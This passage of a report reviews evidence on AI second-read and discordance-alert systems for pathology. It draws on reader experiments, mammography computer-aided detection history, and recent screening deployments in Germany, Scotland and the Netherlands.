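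In experiments where people answered first, they accepted conflicting advice between about 5% and 79% of the time. The order alone can't explain this wide range. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study had to reconsider 33 separate findings on each image, and some complained that the AI was often inaccurate. A pathologist responding to an alert has only one or two questions to answer. But most alerts in a second read are false, so pathologists have less reason to trust them than the ear clinicians had to trust their AI. The estimates of about 45% for r from Brazil and from Ibex's study for the FDA fall within the range found in the experiments.

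Even when an AI is usually right, doctors can lose much of its benefit by rejecting correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and made a decision before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis, while in only 8% a correct suggestion helped them fix a mistake. Endoscopy differs from reading slides, but this result suggests that the algorithm's accuracy alone is not enough to estimate the benefit of a second read.

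Readers who answer before seeing the AI's result may also be less willing to ask for help. When Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists identified a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's result from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These differences are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, they support making a colleague's review compulsory after certain disagreements, as the hospitals in Articulate Pro did. If the first pathologist decides whether to involve anyone else, a colleague may never see a correct alert.

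### When the software agrees

A pathologist can also rely too much on software that agrees with them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in the same tumour-cell experiment. When the experts had been wrong, their average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 if the AI was wrong in the same direction and close to their estimate, and 3.24 if its estimate was further from theirs. In a statistical model, the AI's estimate also had more weight than the expert's own when the two were close, and slightly less when they were far apart.

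The difference in confidence is easier to interpret than the weights. When two estimates are nearly the same, it is hard to model which one influenced the final answer. The researchers also included close estimates only if the final answer was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, which could make the AI look more influential than it was.

Rosbach and colleagues describe a clearer example, a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged the risk of repeated ear infections. When the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, almost no doctors changed it, and these cases made up two thirds of the errors in the study. But doctors might not have changed those diagnoses without AI either. To show that agreement caused the errors to persist, an experiment would need to compare doctors who saw the AI agree with doctors who saw no AI result.

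Explicit reassurance can do more harm when it comes before the reader has decided. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports a pilot study in which radiologists saw AI results, some of them wrong, before deciding whether chest X-rays were abnormal. They missed 2.7% of abnormal cases when they had no AI result, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. The study was designed to include incorrect results, so these percentages don't predict the miss rate in a hospital.

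A discordance alert system avoids that danger because the pathologist has already called the biopsy benign before learning that the algorithm raised no alert. The lack of an alert could still discourage them from returning to a doubtful slide or ordering another stain. None of these experiments tested the lack of an alert separately from an explicit message of agreement, so they can't show how much the lack of an alert alone reassures pathologists.

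### Expecting a check

Testing whether pathologists read less carefully when they expect a check would require comparing their first diagnoses with those of pathologists who don't expect one. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment doesn't allow this comparison, because everyone in the group that answered before seeing the AI's results knew those results would follow, and no group worked without AI. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, but that includes time spent on the AI's results, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone made the first judgement.

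Noti and Chen's experiment with online workers shows that constant advice can change people's first answers on later cases. A more relevant example, though only one, is the English pathologist who postponed a stain on a tiny focus because the software would soon check it.

Reading speed is a poor substitute for a direct test of over-reliance. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues studied how people assigned Gleason grades with AI advice. According to CAP Today, participants decided faster with the AI than without it. They may have looked less carefully, or the advice may have resolved real doubts. The researchers recruited participants through an open Facebook group without checking their credentials. The result also concerns people who had the advice, not people who expected it later.

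### Showing only disagreements

None of these experiments alerted pathologists only when the software disagreed with them. Ibex's 12-pathologist study for the FDA did, but it compared those alerts with unaided reading, not with a staged or concurrent read. It therefore can't show whether hiding the software's result when it agrees works better than showing it.

The ear study suggests one advantage of hiding agreement. Clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's result, but in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with their correct diagnosis. The clinicians may have had second thoughts when they returned to the image, or something in the display other than the AI's main diagnosis may have confused them. A system that showed the AI's result only when it disagreed would not have prompted them to revisit those 33 cases.

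Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, designed a direct test of this kind of display. Members of the public decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their decision. Half of the pairs showed different people, and the AI was right 92.5% of the time. In a second read of benign biopsies, however, missed cancers are rare and most alerts are false, so even a clear result from face matching would be weak evidence of how pathologists would respond.

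In another of their experiments, 80 people could choose whether to request the AI's prediction. They did so in 27% of trials and were about as accurate overall as when they saw it every time. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse if they had to request its prediction. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, though this could be due to chance. People who asked for the advice were also more likely to follow it. Pathologists don't request discordance alerts, so we can't predict from this experiment how they would weigh one, but it suggests that withholding advice can cause some mistakes as well as prevent others.

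### Repeated false alerts

People often adjust their trust to the quality of the advice they receive. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which participants relied less on a less accurate system without being told its accuracy. In another, participants who learned after each decision whether they had been right came to rely more on an AI that had given good advice.

If pathologists learn in the same way, repeated false alerts should make them less likely to accept any alert, including correct ones. The experiments were too short to show how strong this effect would be. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study read 40 images each, while a pathologist using a second read may receive hundreds of alerts over several years.

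The radiologists' comments suggest how frustration might begin. Some described a false flag as an extra step to ignore, or complained of searching for something that wasn't there. But *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes a study by Tolkach in which pathologists found some false alerts useful because the marked areas deserved closer attention and extra stains. False alerts on tissue that resembles cancer might therefore reduce a laboratory's trust less than false alerts on dead fat or a knife mark.

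Telling people how often the AI is wrong can reduce over-reliance. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified simulated tissue samples with an AI's help. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants made errors 13% of the time if told that it was wrong in 20% of cases, 20% of the time if told that it was right in 80% of cases, and 29% of the time if told neither. The warning did not noticeably affect their performance when the advice was correct.

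A laboratory could give its pathologists a similar warning based on its own alert records. But the AI in that experiment was usually right, while most second-read alerts are false. A pathologist who hears how few alerts are correct might dismiss the correct ones too.

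## What radiology's use of software as a second reader shows

Radiologists have used software to check their readings since 1998, so their records cover years of false alerts, which short experiments can't reproduce. Radiology also has better follow-up, because American mammography registries match each examination with later cancer diagnoses. Researchers can therefore count the cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed. None of the pathology laboratories described earlier has published such a count.

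Screening mammograms differ from biopsies in several ways. Radiologists find cancer in roughly 4 to 10 of every 1,000 women they screen, while CorePlus's pathologists found something abnormal in about half of their prostate biopsies. A mammogram is a flat projection in which normal tissue can hide a tumour, whereas a stained slide shows the cells. In many European programmes, two radiologists already read every mammogram. A radiologist who suspects cancer recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, rather than diagnosing it from the mammogram.

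### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, the ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the system marked suspicious regions for the radiologist to look at after finishing an initial reading. It showed its marks even on spots the radiologist had already noticed, so this was a staged read without discordance alerts.

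Early tests were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer appeared after a negative result. With the software's marks, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers considered clear misses, but only 5 of the 20 that had left minimal signs. This supports the earlier argument that software is better at catching lapses than at finding hard cases.

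American radiologists used computer-aided detection software on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for the software's use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

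| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity of radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The software cost more than $400 million a year and brought no overall gain. Radiologists who used it found slightly more DCIS, but they didn't find more invasive cancer or recall more women. A 2008 meta-analysis that Lehman and colleagues cite, however, had found more recalls and no significant gain in cancers detected.

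The last row of the table is the most worrying, because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software, but it is also the least certain. These 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software, compared with 337,572 with it, and they may have used it more often on difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

They offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. One is the number of false marks. Even if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. The other is that radiologists may overlook a cancer because the software hasn't marked it. In a reader study by Taplin that they cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if the software hadn't marked it. Unmarked lesions may be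 harder to recognise, but this is one of the few pieces of evidence that the absence of a mark can reassure a reader.

Lehman and colleagues knew which mammograms radiologists had read with the software, but not when the radiologists had looked at its marks. Some may have looked before finishing their own reading, so the results can't show how well the software works when radiologists finish reading first, as intended. Manufacturers later moved away from that order. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) describes a system for three-dimensional mammograms that radiologists are meant to use while they read.

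### What newer systems have changed

Newer software raises far fewer false alarms, and some of it shows its result only when it disagrees with the radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI. If a radiologist using that viewer called a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a discordance alert marked the region and prompted that radiologist to reconsider.

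Radiologists used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women. They received alerts on 2,233 examinations and accepted 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of alerts ended in a cancer diagnosis, close to the 7.8% alert yield at CorePlus. The yields were similar, even though cancer is much rarer in screening, because the developers had set the threshold to flag only about 1.5% of mammograms.

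After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The difference of one cancer per 1,000 women would amount to about 260 extra cancers, but the confidence interval runs from about 80 to 440.

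The first read wasn't fully independent. The software tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists could see these tags before they started. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged ones may have been easier, or the tags may have made radiologists less careful. Some radiologists preferred to use the AI viewer for tagged mammograms, so the researchers had to adjust the comparison. The researchers don't yet know how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

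de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, kept the first decision cleaner. In the Scottish region of Grampian, readers saw the software's result only after routine double reading had ended without a recall, and only if the software disagreed. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women (12.4%). Two or three readers reviewed each of these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. Four of the 11 had already gone through arbitration, the panel review that settles doubtful cases, so the readers had probably noticed something and decided against a recall.

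Routine reading at Grampian detected 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the study, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site, while the recall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. de Vries and colleagues suggest that readers may have worked differently because they knew about the study. If so, they read more accurately because they expected their work to be checked. But the pandemic had delayed screening, which could also have increased the number of cancers present.

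In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) also added software after double reading and estimated that it found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 cases.

Software can help radiologists even when it is less accurate than they are. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective test of the German design, the software alone was 2.6 percentage points less sensitive and 2.0 points less specific than radiologists alone. Combining the two raised radiologists' sensitivity by 2.6 points and their specificity by 1.0 point. The software must have caught some cancers that the radiologists missed.

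### Checking chest X-rays after the report

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested a check after sign-out, like the one at Seegene. It used 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals, one of them a cancer centre, had already reported. One algorithm looked for abnormalities in the image, while another extracted the findings from the written report. The system flagged an X-ray if the image seemed to show a potentially serious finding that the report didn't mention, such as a lung nodule or a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse).

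The software flagged 5,289 (21.1%) of the X-rays. A radiologist employed by the vendor, Oxipit, reviewed them all and passed 47 to the hospitals, whose radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses. These were 25 nodules, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material). One of the nodules was in a woman with ovarian cancer whose X-ray the original radiologist had reported as normal. A CT scan confirmed the nodule, and doctors diagnosed it as a metastasis.

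Many of the other flags were false detections, but some came from vague reports. If a radiologist wrote "known extensive disease" without listing each nodule, the software could treat the nodules as missed. Nearly 18% of a sample of flagged reports had such wording. Seegene's keyword rules had a similar problem with hedged diagnoses.

| | Chest X-rays, Netherlands | Mammograms, Germany | Mammograms, Scotland |
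|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations checked | 25,104 | 260,739 | 10,889 |
| Who answered the alert first | Vendor's radiologist | The radiologist who made the reading | Two or three readers |
| Alerts | 5,289 (21.1%) | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,345 (12.4%) |
| Confirmed misses or cancers | 35 | 204 | 11 |
| Alerts per confirmed finding | 151 | 11 | 122 |

The Dutch software looked for several kinds of finding, which partly explains its many alerts. Topff and colleagues contrast it with a narrower system that Cavallo tested on emergency CT scans. That system looked only for unreported lung nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and radiologists amended the reports for 34 of them.

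### What an intermediate reviewer changes

The vendor's radiologist reviewed the 5,289 alerts in less than five hours, or about three seconds each. That left only 47 for the hospitals' radiologists to consider. About three quarters of those were correct, so the radiologists had much better reason to take each alert seriously.

However, nobody at the hospitals saw the 5,242 alerts that the vendor's radiologist dismissed, so the study can't show how many of them were real missed findings. Three seconds may be enough to reject an obvious false alarm, but a subtle nodule can look like a false alarm. In Scotland, reviewers spent more than 30 seconds on eight of the 11 cancers they found. The vendor's radiologist could also take longer over difficult cases, but had to make most decisions almost instantly.

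*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* gives direct evidence that reviewers dismiss correct alerts. In this British study of 50,000 women with long-term follow-up, 22 readers arbitrated cases where needed. They removed many of the software's false alarms but also dismissed its alerts for some women later found to have cancer.

If q is the chance that the intermediate reviewer passes on a correct alert, the earlier formula for the misses left at the end changes from m(1 − sr) to m(1 − sqr). The reviewer helps patients only if r rises enough to make up for the correct alerts lost. Suppose pathologists accept 45% of correct alerts when most alerts are false, as they seem to have done in Brazil and in Ibex's study for the FDA. If filtering raised that to 90%, the reviewer could lose up to half of the correct alerts before more cancers went uncorrected.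 Nobody has measured whether filtering raises r that much.

The reviewer's access to the patient's history also matters. The vendor's radiologist had no earlier images, and three of the 12 findings the hospitals rejected were already known and unchanged. The Scottish reviewers could compare earlier mammograms, and they gave the lack of any notable change as the reason for 54% of their dismissals. A reviewer employed by the vendor may also prefer to pass on only the surest cases, since a hospital will judge the product by the alerts it sees.

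### How radiologists treat a reading from AI

With a human reviewer, the next reader has to judge a person's opinion instead of an AI's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether this difference matters, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI made the first readings. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases, with boxes around whatever the first reader had found suspicious, and could accept, reject or add marks. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether to show the AI's first reading or a radiologist's, and whether to say which it was.

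The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists when its threshold was set to match their average sensitivity. Its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

| | Radiologist read first | AI read first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first reading | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
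| Agreement between first and second readers | 93% | 80% |

The second readers compensated for more than half of the AI's deficit in accuracy. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done the first reading, mostly because second readers rejected its false alarms. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who had read first, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they didn't. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the paper's full table of outcomes implies a correction rate of 12.1%, which is lower than either figure.

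Because of this scepticism, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. Sossavi and colleagues cite similar evidence from a Swedish trial, in which the AI's flags carried less weight in consensus discussions than radiologists' flags did.

In a human-first design, the reader also knows that the opinion they are judging comes from software. The same scepticism should therefore lower both w, the chance of accepting a false alert, and r, the chance of accepting a correct one. If a colleague endorsed an alert before the first pathologist saw it, the pathologist might reject fewer correct alerts.

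The rest of the experiment is harder to apply to discordance alerts, because the second readers saw the boxes before they had formed their own view and had no recorded diagnosis to defend. The results don't show how readily people abandon a diagnosis they have already made, or how carefully they make one when they expect a check. Radiologists could also find most of the marked cancers unaided, while a discordance alert is useful only for a cancer the reader has missed.

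### What transfers to pathology

The low yields in screening mostly don't transfer to pathology. In the worked example, where 3% of benign diagnoses hide a cancer, 22% of alerts are correct when s is 90%. At a rate closer to screening, with a cancer hidden in only 0.1% of normal readings, fewer than 1% of the same software's alerts would be correct. A laboratory can therefore expect a better yield than the Scottish programme's if its software raises no more false alarms per case than the programme's did.

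Radiology's workload savings don't transfer to most pathology laboratories. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated AI as one of the two readers on 275,900 mammography cases. Arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, but total human work fell by 30% to 45% because the software replaced a radiologist. Where only one pathologist reads a benign biopsy, there is no second pathologist for the software to replace.

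Wrong revisions are potentially more dangerous in pathology than in radiology. A radiologist who accepts a false alert recalls a healthy woman, and further tests will usually clear her. A wrong cancer diagnosis from a pathologist can lead straight to treatment, so getting stains or a colleague's opinion before revising a report is more important than the equivalent check in screening. The pathologist can often settle the question by staining tissue already in the laboratory, without calling the patient back.

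Mammography software improved radiologists' sensitivity on selected old cases but brought no measurable benefit across hundreds of thousands of examinations in practice. Studies of archived slides, including those behind Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, could mislead in the same way. The early mammography software was much less accurate than current pathology systems, so its failure doesn't mean they will fail. But pathologists, like radiologists, have to pick out the few correct alerts from many false ones, and the German results suggest that keeping alerts rare helps.

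Laboratories also need to recheck the threshold when equipment changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on old images from five British services, but its threshold needed recalibrating after installation at 12 sites. The software in Scotland recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of an update to the mammography machines. A new slide scanner or a change in staining could have the same effect in pathology.

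An intermediate reviewer could work in pathology for alerts that a trained person can dismiss at a glance. At Maccabi, up to three quarters of the breast alerts might qualify, since they needed no extra sections or stains. A reviewer who spent three seconds on each alert could not safely dismiss the other quarter. The laboratory would also have to mix a sample of known missed cancers into the routine alerts to find out how many correct alerts the reviewer was dismissing.
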